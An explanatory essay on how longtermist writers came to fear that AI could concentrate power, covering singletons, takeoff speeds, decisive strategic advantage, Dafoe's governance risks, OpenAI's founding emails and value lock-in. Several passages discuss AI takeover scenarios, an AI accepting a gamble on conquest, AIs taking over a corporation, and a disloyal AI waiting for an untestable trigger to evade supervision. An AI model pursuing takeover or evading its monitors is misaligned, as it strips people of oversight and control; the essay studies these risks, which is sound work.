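# How longtermists came to worry that AI could concentrate power

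## What is a singleton, and how was AI supposed to create one?

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. If humanity lasts, nearly everyone who will ever live has yet to be born, so longtermists argue that an event that permanently sets the course of civilization matters more than almost any event whose effects fade. Since the early 2000s, writers who hold this view have asked whether artificial intelligence could set that course by putting one person, group or machine in charge of the world.

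Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all tasks at least as well as a human. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and estimates of its length range from minutes to centuries. Much of the argument about world domination depends on that estimate.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. A misaligned superintelligence might seize the world for its own purposes. Solving alignment would still leave open the important question of who holds power, because an aligned superintelligence obeys somebody.

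### Bostrom's singleton

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), a short note that a philosophy journal printed in 2006. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The domain must include everyone within reach. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies could reach it, and two singletons could coexist only if they were too far apart to affect each other.

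Many arrangements fit the definition, including a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody can threaten or thwart, and a human mind copied onto a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world. Some of Bostrom's examples have no ruler. Advanced cultures might all converge on the same values, or a moral code might require its followers to favour one another. Once enough people had adopted the code and could detect cheats, the rest would gain by joining too, until everyone followed it. A singleton need not be oppressive or even noticeable. Its inhabitants could pursue conflicting goals, as citizens of a liberal democracy do, and a machine singleton might do no more than keep the peace.

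These forms of singleton share the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which each party acts in its own interest and the result is one they would all rather avoid. Bostrom's examples are arms races, a race to colonize space that uses up the resources everyone is competing for, and evolutionary pressures that lead a population to a terrible outcome. He also included extreme inequality. A state, an elite group or an individual might gain a decisive technological advantage, through superintelligence or advanced nanotechnology, and use it to harm the rest of humanity or take enormous resources for itself.

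That last example contains most of the later worry about AI and power, and Bostrom listed it among the *advantages* of a singleton. He saw that the privileged group might go on to form a singleton of its own, but argued that one set up beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. The danger and the remedy are therefore both singletons, differing in who builds them and when. The remedy is awkward because an authority strong enough to stop every would-be world ruler already has the powers such a ruler would want.

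Bostrom acknowledged that a singleton could turn out badly. When a single state goes bad, the rest of the world limits the damage: competitors overtake it, neighbours intervene, people emigrate, foreign technology spreads into it, and its reformers can point to better-run societies. A bad singleton would have no outside world to limit the damage. "All the eggs are in one basket," as Bostrom put it. A singleton might keep a variety of societies within it as insurance, but only if it was good to begin with. Creating one by force, against powerful opponents, would have its own downsides and risks, and in some situations so would trying to prevent one.

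He nonetheless thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, a claim he called the singleton hypothesis. His first reason was the historical trend toward larger political units, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to international bodies. His second was that surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI could make central control easier, though cryptography might make it harder. A catastrophe could also build support for world government, as the two world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations. Or one agency might get far enough ahead in AI or nanotechnology to stop everyone else from catching up. Once formed, a singleton might remain stable forever.

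The trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because every band, chiefdom and state in the series had rivals, and the step from a few powers to one has no precedent. But the hypothesis is also fairly undemanding. It has no deadline, and either a dictator or a self-enforcing moral code accepted worldwide would make it true. Someone can therefore accept it and still think rule by a tyrant or a machine quite unlikely.

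### From a head start to world domination

In 2006 a technological lead was one of several routes to a singleton, but in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) it became the main one. Katja Grace (2014) traced the argument with page references in *Superintelligence 7*, a chapter summary for an online reading group. The book's fifth chapter opens, at page 78, with the question of whether a single AI project will get to dictate the future. To do so, the project would need a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. Bostrom made separate arguments for a project gaining this advantage and for its using the advantage to form a singleton.

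Whether the leader gains the advantage depends on how large its lead in capability is. That lead depends on the time between projects and the speed of takeoff. Bostrom found that leaders in comparable historical races had been a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. He distinguished three speeds of takeoff, which the economist Robin Hanson set out in a 2014 review on Overcoming Bias: fast (minutes, hours or days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one.

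Suppose a rival is six months behind. If takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes about twenty-five weeks before the rival starts, and has that long to act as the only superintelligence in the world. If takeoff lasts five years at a steady pace, the rival has covered nine tenths of the climb when the leader completes it. In general, with a lag *L* and a takeoff of length *T*, the rival trails by

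*L* / *T* of the climb, or by the whole climb if *L* is longer than *T*.

This calculation is greatly simplified. It assumes that both projects follow the same path at the same speed, six months apart, and that nobody steals, sells, leaks or sabotages anything. It also assumes that the leader does not use its early superiority to hinder the rival, and that capability rises at a constant rate.

Bostrom expected progress to accelerate, rather than follow a straight line, once the system did most of the work of improving itself, a point he named the crossover. In that case, he argued at page 82, a project that starts just behind can be far inferior when the leader finishes, even if the two takeoffs overlap. Suppose, as an invented example, that capability doubles every time the remaining time halves, over the same five years and with the same six-month lag. The leader starts out a tenth more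 capable than the rival. It is seven times as capable with a month to go and twenty-seven times as capable with a week to go, though the lag is still six months. A takeoff of several years can therefore produce a decisive gap if most of the gain comes at the end.

The gap also depends on whether ideas spread, whether governments regulate the winner or take its gains, and whether staying ahead gets easier or harder as the lead grows. Grace's summary also includes the use of AI to solve problems of loyalty. Conspirators have always had to trust one another, and a project that needed fewer people would have fewer people to trust. Bostrom allowed that a project building superintelligence might be quite small if most of the needed insights were already public, and he distinguished the number of people who work on a project from the number who control it. He also expected large powers to want to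 monitor the projects or take them over if they saw an intelligence explosion coming. A small project designed for secrecy from the start might escape them.

He concluded that without extensive collaboration beforehand, one project would probably go through the transition alone and a singleton would follow. He added that a superintelligence with a decisive advantage would be more likely than a human group to use it to form a singleton (pp. 87–89).

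Risk aversion is part of the reason. One member of the reading group, writing as Larks, applied Bostrom's point to the years when only the United States had atomic bombs. The American government would probably have declined a gamble with even odds of world hegemony and destruction. An AI might accept it if it had no aversion to risk, no moral rules against conquest, and a chance to gain the resources of the reachable universe. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world with its bombs, any small group inside the country would have found that hard to do. The strength of the historical case is doubtful anyway. Another member pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities might not have been decisive.

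The comparison is about willingness to take over, and it assumes an AI that has ambitious goals and will do anything to achieve them. It doesn't cover a reckless person who already controls such an AI, a case that was not yet the main worry in 2014.

### Would one project really pull away?

Hanson objected in his review that the book never explained how a small project could out-innovate everyone else put together. He compared the idea to a medieval blacksmith who forges "industry" by himself and demands that everyone in town bow down. In his view, intelligence is skill at many mental tasks, and it comes from many separate, well-honed modules, so there is no single place to improve it. A system that innovates well in many fields would need better versions of thousands of modules, far more than one project of the size that built bombs or rockets could produce. He also argued that using better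 software to speed up software development gives a project no edge if outsiders can do the same. Secrecy keeps rivals from copying the project, but the project then gives up revenue it could have used to grow.

Hanson made one exception, for software copies of human brains, which he thought could arrive suddenly because a copy that almost works is of little use. He expected no such jump in ordinary software, which he thought might take centuries to rival human abilities.

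That timetable turned out to be wrong, and so did the picture of thousands of hand-built modules, since one general-purpose model now handles work from law to chip design. But the point about *local* growth still holds, because it requires only that several projects improve at about the same time and by about the same means.

In a guest passage in Grace's reading group, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that new technologies usually spread, because their owners make more by selling them than by keeping them to themselves. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the world. When another member objected that a project could seize armies or steal wealth without producing half of world output, Christiano replied that theft works only if the AI is better at it than everyone else. He thought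 it more likely that others would confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast and surprising gains could bring a decisive advantage, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

So the disagreement shifted to speed. In a 2018 post, "Takeoff speeds", Christiano argued that a somewhat worse AI is easier to build than an excellent one, so it will come first and will have transformed the world before the excellent one arrives. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, which is that world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had debated Hanson on the same question in 2008, replied that near misses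 can be almost worthless. His example was that chimpanzees share most of the machinery of the human brain but do not get a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for building rockets, while developers select AI systems for usefulness at every stage.

The labels made the two camps look further apart than they were. Christiano would call a takeoff of a few years "slow", while Bostrom would call it moderate. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that the forecaster Tom Davidson estimated it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. He estimated that significantly superhuman systems would follow within another year. Such progress would be gradual but still very fast. If it were steady over the three years, a rival six months behind would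 trail by a sixth of the total progress.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes on AI forecasting, challenged the gradualists on their own premises. He granted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed. But he argued that a power thirty years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance against the whole world of 1910. At ten to a hundred times the speed, a thirty-year lead shrinks to between about four months and three years, and technology companies often have leads of that length.

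Kokotajlo's answer to Hanson's question was that a project could get ahead by hoarding its discoveries. If every project can use all public discoveries plus its own secret ones, the project with the most secret discoveries is ahead of each rival, even though the rest of the world combined produces far more ideas. He thought secrets could hold for long enough, since the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its bomb. Even in the future Christiano described, he saw at least a 30% chance that one project or AI would gain the ability to take over the world.

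By January 2021 he had retracted the argument. "My original argument was wrong," he wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a project holds thirty private ideas and its rival finds ten a year, the lead is three years. If the rival becomes ten times faster, it can find thirty ideas in less than four months. When every project keeps all its ideas private, the lead in time holds steady while the gap in ideas widens, just as two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart get farther apart in distance. But if nine tenths of the leader's new ideas are public, the lead in time shrinks fast.

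The correction is more damaging than any of the objections Kokotajlo had tried to answer. It also turns a vague dispute about speed into a measurable question about what share of the relevant research happens inside the leading project. Kokotajlo guessed, without a model to support the figure, that 30% in one corporation at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough.

Kokotajlo also kept an argument that did not depend on the economics. Christiano had agreed that a major nation might pull far enough ahead to win a war, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that small entities often gain control of large ones. He imagined a corporation that had no hope of winning a war against the American government but took it over through lobbying, activism and some skullduggery, using advanced technology. He usually imagined that AIs had taken over the corporation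 first, but the same methods could work without that step, and then the company's leaders would end up in charge.

### How close the leaders are now

The leading developers are close together. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI produces by combining many tests into one score. Both had 169 points, and Google's best model had 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By 11 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Later that month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra alongside Fable 5.2 at the top of the index, and found that neither could do Epoch's own work to the standard it expects of employees. The ranking also depends on the test.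 *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks, although the model did badly at software engineering.

Points on the index convert very roughly into time. On a cybersecurity version of the index, Mantell and Stewart scored the best model with freely downloadable weights at 160 and the leaders at 171, a gap they equated with six to seven months. If the general index moves at roughly that rate, the three points between Google and the front in October amounted to about two months.

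So far this is the pattern Hanson and Christiano expected. It is weaker evidence about the future than it seems, because the scores cover only models that outsiders can test, not what a company keeps to itself, which is where Kokotajlo's hoarded ideas would be. The importance of a lag also depends on how long the takeoff lasts. A rival two months behind would be one thirtieth of the way behind at the end of a steady five-year takeoff, but would not even have started by the end of a one-week takeoff.

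## When did the people who control AI become a worry of their own?

Most of the debate about takeoff was over whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. People in that debate usually worried about the AI the project would build, and much less about a human owner whom the AI obeyed. Two older fears led up to the worry about human owners: that new technology would make tyrannical governments harder to remove, and that a single company would reach AGI first.

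### Tyranny before AI

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, wrote a chapter called "The Totalitarian Threat" for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for a thousand or more. Spread evenly, that is about half a percent per century. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries never falls, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. He must therefore have given a single world state at most a 20% chance, since a quarter of anything higher would exceed his 5% total.

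Caplan's main fear was world government. Technology mattered to him mostly where it could solve the problem of succession, and he didn't think surveillance would. Better surveillance would help a regime find dissidents, but regimes had already kept whole nations afraid by jailing a few thousand people a year. The real danger to these regimes came from closet sceptics inside the ruling party.

Caplan's chapter mentions AI as a route to world rule only in a footnote, where he answered Bostrom's 2006 note. He thought modern communications would spread any breakthrough before its discoverer could realign world politics. Hanson and Christiano later made the same assumption that breakthroughs would spread quickly. If it is wrong, Caplan's reason for leaving AI in a footnote no longer holds. In a 2008 post for Econlib, he repeated the 5% estimate and told readers that if the chapter made them fear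 for their own future, they were taking him too seriously.

### Dafoe's four catastrophes

A decade later Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, set out a programme for the new field in *AI Governance* (2018). It runs to some fifty pages and consists largely of questions for other people to answer. Near the start, Dafoe listed four sources of catastrophic risk:

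1. **Robust totalitarianism.** Lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors could shift power from the public to elites, and especially to leaders. Even democracies would be vulnerable.
2. **Great-power war.** AI could give one side a first-strike advantage, or threaten to shift the balance of power so far that a rival attacks while it still can. It could also make a crisis escalate faster than people can manage.
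3. **Misaligned superhuman AI.** Systems that do not share human values could cause extinction or some other permanent loss. Dafoe thought this much more likely if companies or countries were racing, because safety work takes time.
4. **Value erosion from competition.** Even if the world escapes the other three, rivals may have to keep sacrificing what they care about in order to keep up with one another.

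Dafoe did not rank these or assign them probabilities. But he treated rule by an elite that uses AI against everyone else as a catastrophe in its own right, and explained how it could come about. In Bostrom's 2006 note, such an elite had been one example in a list of coordination problems.

Dafoe thought it plausible that people's searches, emails and movements would soon reveal their intentions and social networks as well as their behaviour. A ruler with that information could find opposition groups and disrupt them, and could win over some other people with persuasion aimed at individuals. If people protested anyway, the ruler would need force. Dafoe saw autonomous weapons removing an old safeguard, since a dictator could use them to repress the public without the consent of officers or soldiers.

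He made the point more vividly in a podcast interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He said that many authoritarian governments fell because the army would not fire on citizens, but that if a weapon's chain of command bypasses human beings, no soldier can refuse to fire it. He thought this could happen with the AI of 2018, given more data, sensors and computing power. A 2025 report on coups built on the same point.

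Caplan's doubts about surveillance apply to the first part of this story, but not to lie detection, which could expose the closet sceptics he thought regimes had most to fear. Nor do they apply to the argument about soldiers. That argument has a different weakness, which is that somebody has to build, maintain and command the weapons. A dictator would still need some people's consent, though perhaps that of a few hundred technicians instead of an army.

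### Wealth, advisers and votes

Dafoe named six factors that seemed especially important to whether a government stays liberal and democratic. They are the distribution of wealth and of control over economic assets, and the technologies of surveillance, repression, persuasion, personal advice and collective action.

The last two could favour citizens. An AI adviser could help people take part in politics with better information and less effort. Software could search social media for people who support neglected positions and bring them together in a coalition. Dafoe gave the example of an American voter who would back a third-party candidate if 40% of the electorate agreed to do the same. Such a voter currently has no easy way to make that offer, so they vote for one of the two large parties.

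Surveillance might also be made compatible with liberty, because some cryptographic methods let a computer search encrypted data for evidence of crime without exposing the rest. Dafoe cited a 2018 talk by his colleague Ben Garfinkel, *The Future of Surveillance Doesn't Need to Be Dystopian*. In 2021, Garfinkel wrote the essay *Is Democracy a Fad?*

The order in which these tools arrive matters. Dafoe suspected that a good personal adviser would need something close to AGI, and so would arrive after the tools of repression. That now looks too pessimistic, since chatbots that can explain a bill or compare two manifestos are in general use, and no army has yet replaced its soldiers with machines. But it is unclear whether a chatbot gives its user any political power, particularly if the user's government can read the conversation.

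On wealth, Dafoe argued that digital products favour the largest seller because an extra copy costs almost nothing. AI lets many more products be digital, and a popular service also collects more data it can use to improve. He wrote that there was effectively one search engine (Google), one social network (Facebook) and one online marketplace (Amazon). The growth of such "superstar firms", he wrote, plausibly explained why workers' share of national income was falling. With human-level AI, he expected that share to keep shrinking.

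This increases inequality because people own capital less equally than they earn wages. If labour receives a share *s* of all income, and some group earns a share *w* of wages and owns a share *k* of capital, the group's share of income is

*s* × *w* + (1 − *s*) × *k*.

In a made-up example, the richest tenth earn 30% of wages and own 70% of capital. When wages make up 60% of all income, this group receives 46% of the total. When wages make up only 10%, it receives 66%, even though nobody's share of wages or capital has changed.

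Dafoe gave little support for the step from income to political power. He pointed to a large literature on inequality and government and recommended that someone review it. He also expected the public to demand redistribution from the dominant firms, which would work against the concentration of power. For AI itself, he forecast an international oligopoly, with a few firms taking most of the value. That forecast fits the close race between today's leading developers better than his three examples of monopoly do, and a few competing firms threaten democracy less than a single firm would.

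Dafoe added that the questions about domestic politics were "generally less relevant to short timelines", such as AGI within ten years. He didn't say why, but the likely reason is that inequality and changes of regime usually take decades to play out. The survey of AI researchers that he cited gave about a 10% chance of AI better than humans at everything within a decade, so on those odds there was about a 90% chance that the questions would keep their full relevance. He wasn't dismissing the subject, then, but his remark gave readers who expected AGI soon a reason to work on something else.

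The remark also fits some of Dafoe's questions much better than others. A fall in the labour share would be slow. By his own account, a willing government could build the systems for robotic repression with existing technology. If AGI did arrive within ten years, who controlled it would become a more pressing question. He did ask whether it matters how the leader in an AI race is governed, but he put that question under international security.

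### The "AGI dictatorship" emails

OpenAI's founders worried about a tyrant who, unlike the one in Dafoe's first scenario, might not need a state. According to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026), they presented OpenAI as an alternative to Google DeepMind because they feared that a single technology giant would monopolise the most powerful AI. In 2017 they began to fear that one of their own group would monopolise it.

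By that summer the founders had concluded that AGI would cost billions of dollars and that they needed a for-profit company to raise the money. OpenAI (2024) later published its own account of the negotiations, while it was a party to a lawsuit over them. In that account, Elon Musk demanded a majority of the shares, the job of chief executive and absolute control, and the others refused.

On 20 September 2017, two of OpenAI's founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, sent Musk and Sam Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". A passage quoted under *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman* gives their purpose as making the future good and avoiding "an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create one, and told Musk it was therefore a bad idea to set up a company in which he himself could become a dictator. The terms under discussion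 offered Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to a line quoted by Futurism.

They had doubts about Altman too. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that they asked him whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces Musk's reply, in which he said he had had enough. Musk resigned as co-chair the following February.

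Brockman and Sutskever were bargaining over who would run the company, so talk of dictatorship served their interests. But they suspected a rival, a partner and, more mildly, OpenAI's future leader, which suggests that they worried more about the position than about any one person who might hold it. The courts haven't settled whose version of 2017 is right. A jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 without ruling on their merits, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

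OpenAI's 2018 Charter expressed a milder form of the worry in public. In it OpenAI promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". The Charter does not define "unduly" or name anyone who would judge. Its promise on safety is far more specific. If another safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. A typical trigger would be that the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Keeping that promise would make a dangerous race less likely, but it would also leave one fewer independent project when AGI was close, which is when independence would matter most.

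In April 2026 OpenAI made resisting the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few" its first principle, in Altman's *Our principles* (2026). Altman described the danger as a small handful of companies controlling superintelligence, a group that would include OpenAI.

### Second to misalignment

In these years, the worry about human rulers was the smaller one in print. Dafoe gave about three pages to forms of government, seven to international security, which he called potentially the most important place to look, and nine to AI safety. In a 2017 talk at EA Global, a conference for people trying to do as much good as they can, he spoke about alignment, arms races and economic nationalism, but did not mention repression at home. He did say that Altman and Hassabis were asking what voting rule should govern a superintelligence once they had built it, which treats control as a design problem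 for well-meaning developers.

Page counts and one talk are crude evidence. Published work may also understate what people privately feared; the founders' emails, for example, came out only because Musk sued. The field was also tiny. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that his centre had almost a dozen people and that AI strategy was about two years behind AI safety. He thought AI researchers had noticed the dangers first because social scientists were further from the technology. If he was right, power got less attention partly because the people trained to study it arrived later.

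The two worries also have opposite remedies. Dafoe wrote that to keep the world safe from misaligned AI, governments might need central control over AI development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects and the ability to shut them down. This "may require concentration of power and authority", though a group of cooperating powers might manage without it. One model he considered was a global agency with a monopoly on the technology. He wanted the least intrusive arrangement that would work, and pointed to elections, independent courts and the division of power as ways to protect it from capture.

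Caplan had warned in 2008 that people who unite the world against a catastrophe might bring about a worse one. The career-advice group 80,000 Hours shares the concern in its profile *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, but does not consider a permanent totalitarian regime "particularly likely". Anyone who thinks misalignment is much more likely than tyranny may see some concentration of power as an acceptable tradeoff. That comparison requires an estimate of how likely tyranny is, and Caplan, the only writer discussed here who gave one, almost entirely left AI out of his.

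## Could AI make one group's rule or values permanent?

Longtermists care about how long a regime could last about as much as whether one will arise. In a 2006 note, Bostrom allowed that a singleton might remain stable forever, but fifteen years later the arguments for this were still thin. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, admitted in *Weak point in most important century lock-in* (2021) that his own treatment was "pretty hand-wavy". He linked to *Value lock-in notes* (2021), an informal review by the physicist Jess Riedel, formerly of Open Philanthropy, of the arguments for and against the idea that an AGI could make its goals permanent.

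*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) developed an unfinished report by Riedel into a much fuller argument. It makes three claims that assume AGI exists. First, it will be possible to store detailed values far into the future without losing any information. Second, with enough investment, it will be possible to build AI-staffed institutions that pursue those values faithfully. Third, if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could last for millions of years, perhaps trillions.

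### What lock-in means

By their definition, an event locks in an important feature of the long-term future if that feature was notably uncertain beforehand and much less uncertain afterwards. Human extinction is an example. They were most concerned about value lock-in, in which the values of everyone with power narrow to a small part of the earlier range and are very unlikely to leave it. It need not last forever, and a few million years would be enough.

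The philosopher Toby Ord had defined lock-in differently in *The Precipice* (2020), as a state in which key aspects of a civilization's future are "almost impossible to change". Applying this definition requires specifying who would be unable to change them. Imagine a world government run by AIs that could amend its constitution at any time but never will, because they dislike any amendment. It is unclear whether the constitution is locked in under Ord's definition, but it is under the 2022 definition, because a very well-informed observer would predict that it will stay in place.

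Finnveden and colleagues acknowledged a drawback of their definition of lock-in. It treats a ruler who freezes his first guess about the good society the same way as a people who have reflected for centuries, are still willing to listen, and are unlikely to change their minds. Calling a society "locked in" is therefore not in itself a criticism.

### Why regimes have fallen so far

No government has lasted anything like a million years, which looks like strong evidence against the idea. The reply is that governments have fallen for particular reasons, four of which the paper discusses, and that AI could remove those reasons.

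**Foreign intervention.** Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before other states destroyed it. Outsiders can also unsettle a regime without invading. Japan had almost completely given up guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853, and Caplan argued that Soviet party members lost faith partly because people elsewhere were visibly richer and happier. A world government would face no such outside pressure because there would be no other states.

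**Ageing and death.** Leaders die, and their successors may want something else. Medicine might end ageing, and an AI doesn't age at all.

**New technology.** Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy. Printing helped Protestantism spread. Such disruptions would end once a civilization had invented every important technology. They might stop mattering sooner if one coalition were so far ahead that no invention could help a powerless group overtake it.

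Many coups succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside. Loyal machines would do neither, as Dafoe had warned, so an internal rebellion would have to defeat a far stronger opponent.

The evidence on ageing is mixed. Caplan considered succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, but Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, estimated that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. These findings are compatible because a dictator who doesn't die of old age can still lose power through a coup or invasion. Removing one cause leaves more time for the others to occur. By the same reasoning, removing all four together could lengthen a regime's life by much more than the sum of the gains from removing each alone.

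### A perfect record

The first claim is the easiest to defend. People can already influence later generations through writing, but writing records too little of what they meant to settle every later dispute. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a technology they never imagined. With AGI, a founder could leave behind a mind that had spent years learning what the founder meant, including in unusual cases, and that could answer new questions. If it becomes possible to copy a human brain into software, founders could leave behind copies of themselves.

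Hardware errors would gradually damage any such record, but keeping several copies and trusting the majority deals with that remarkably well. Suppose each copy has an independent 1% chance of corruption. A majority of three is wrong only if at least two copies fail, which has probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

With five copies, at least three must fail, and the probability falls to about 0.001%.

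Even that is too high over very long periods. If each copy has a 1% risk of damage per year, and someone restores the damaged copies from the majority every year, five copies would last about 100,000 years on average. Fifteen copies would have only about a 0.06% chance of failing at any time in a billion years. Engineers also have codes that are far more efficient than plain repetition.

The calculations depend on the data being digital, so that a repaired copy exactly matches the original and small inaccuracies don't build up. They also depend on errors being independent. One meteor could destroy fifteen copies kept in the same building, so the institution would have to spread them around the world and eventually beyond it.

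### A faithful reader

Error correction guarantees that a computer stores its data and runs its program correctly, but it doesn't prevent changes that come from running the program correctly, such as learning. An AI that has to act in the world must keep learning. If its goals are separate from everything else it knows, learning won't change them. In humans, though, values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and new experiences sometimes shift them. An AGI's values might be spread out and shift in the same way.

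Even a fixed goal depends on concepts whose meaning can change. Suppose an AI must preserve government by "the people", and then someone creates digital minds. The wording is the same in every copy of the constitution, but it doesn't settle whether the new minds can vote.

Finnveden and colleagues therefore tried to design an institution that would stay the same even if its members drifted. When a new or especially important decision came up, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI, which would have had no time to drift, and tell it only what it needed to know. Several copies could learn the facts in different ways and then debate the answer. The institution could frequently reset AIs doing routine work to a tested state. AIs that needed long experience could work under supervisors with less exposure to anything that might cause drift.

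A majority vote among AIs with different backgrounds would cancel out drift that is effectively random, but it would do little about an argument that persuades all of them. The institution could look for such arguments by testing AIs in simulations and inspecting their internal computations. But some tests are impossible to stage. A disloyal AI might wait for a signal that is easy to recognise but practically impossible to fake, such as the factors of an enormous number. The proposed solution was to supervise an AI closely whenever it met a kind of input that nobody could have tested.

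If all else failed, the institution could forbid dangerous lines of thought, or even halt philosophy or all technological and social change. This is the most convincing of the safeguards, because little would cause an AI to change if it encountered nothing new. It also greatly narrows the range of values the method could preserve. A regime that wants only obedience can accept stagnation, but a society that values discovery would have to give up part of what it was trying to protect.

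All this assumes that alignment is solved. The authors thought that solving an easier version of the problem would be enough, because the AI would only need to be human-level. A dominant institution could also take its time and use slow, expensive methods that would lose in a competitive market. If alignment failed, they expected AI takeover rather than a return to ordinary politics.

### Nobody left to object

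The third claim is that an institution with unchallenged military and economic power could use loyal AIs for every essential task, so its enemies could not hurt it with a strike or a boycott. It would still need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power, or escaping into space to start again.

In the extreme case, a dominant institution could assign an AI to watch each person. By one estimate, renting computing power roughly equal to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or about seven times the world's economic output. But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. Another decade at those rates would reduce the annual cost to between $2.3 trillion and $117 trillion, and AGI might make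 the world much richer in the meantime. The authors also doubted that a dominant institution would need to watch people so closely.

They made an exception for alien civilizations, which might be just as powerful but probably wouldn't be within reach for billions of years. Cybersecurity was their main source of uncertainty about how much control would be needed, because a centralized world might be vulnerable to a single devastating hack.

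### Possible is not the same as likely

The authors considered their arguments about storing information and resisting enemies solid, but were less certain of those about alignment and drift. They were especially confident that a civilization could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, since it could stagnate. Leaving aliens aside, they thought it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. They thought their arguments fairly robustly supported at least a 20% chance that this was feasible.

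Caplan's 5% was a forecast of what *will* happen, so that 20% is not comparable to it. Finnveden and colleagues were estimating whether people who wanted a trillion-year institution, and had the support of the world's great powers, *could* build one. They stressed this difference and said little about how likely such an institution was. People have wanted permanence before. The pharaoh Akhenaten, for example, tried to erase Egypt's other gods, but their worship returned after his death. Rivals might also welcome an AI that could enforce a compromise neither side trusted the other to keep. The largest obstacle was still getting the great powers to agree.

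They also thought stability could be good. Liberal democracy and basic rights may need some of it to survive, and without it a bad regime could always arise later and lock itself in. An institution might be designed to resist all changes except those people endorse, such as changes that come from voting or moral reflection. The same mechanisms would preserve a tyrant's rule or a constitution, so who sets them up and what those people leave open to change matter more than the mechanisms themselves.

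### MacAskill's molten glass

The idea reached a much larger audience through William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford and co-founder of 80,000 Hours. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022) he compared history to molten glass, which people can blow into many shapes until it cools. His main example in the fourth chapter is the period of China's Hundred Schools of Thought, when Confucians, Legalists, Daoists and Mohists competed for influence. *What is value lock-in*, by A Happier World, recounts how the Qin dynasty suppressed its rivals' schools, and how Confucianism later became dominant and stayed so until 1912.

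MacAskill also described attempts to end competition between values. The Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229 killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France, and by 1350 the sect had vanished from Europe. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I burned Protestants, and Elizabeth I then executed Catholics.

He thought the modern world was in a global version of the Hundred Schools, and that AI could end it. Rulers could build AGIs that shared their goals, write goals into an AGI directly, or upload their own minds. These AGIs and uploaded minds could copy themselves without limit and would never age. If one set of values won everywhere, no competitor would remain to dislodge it. He thought conquest might well be the most likely way for one set of values to win.

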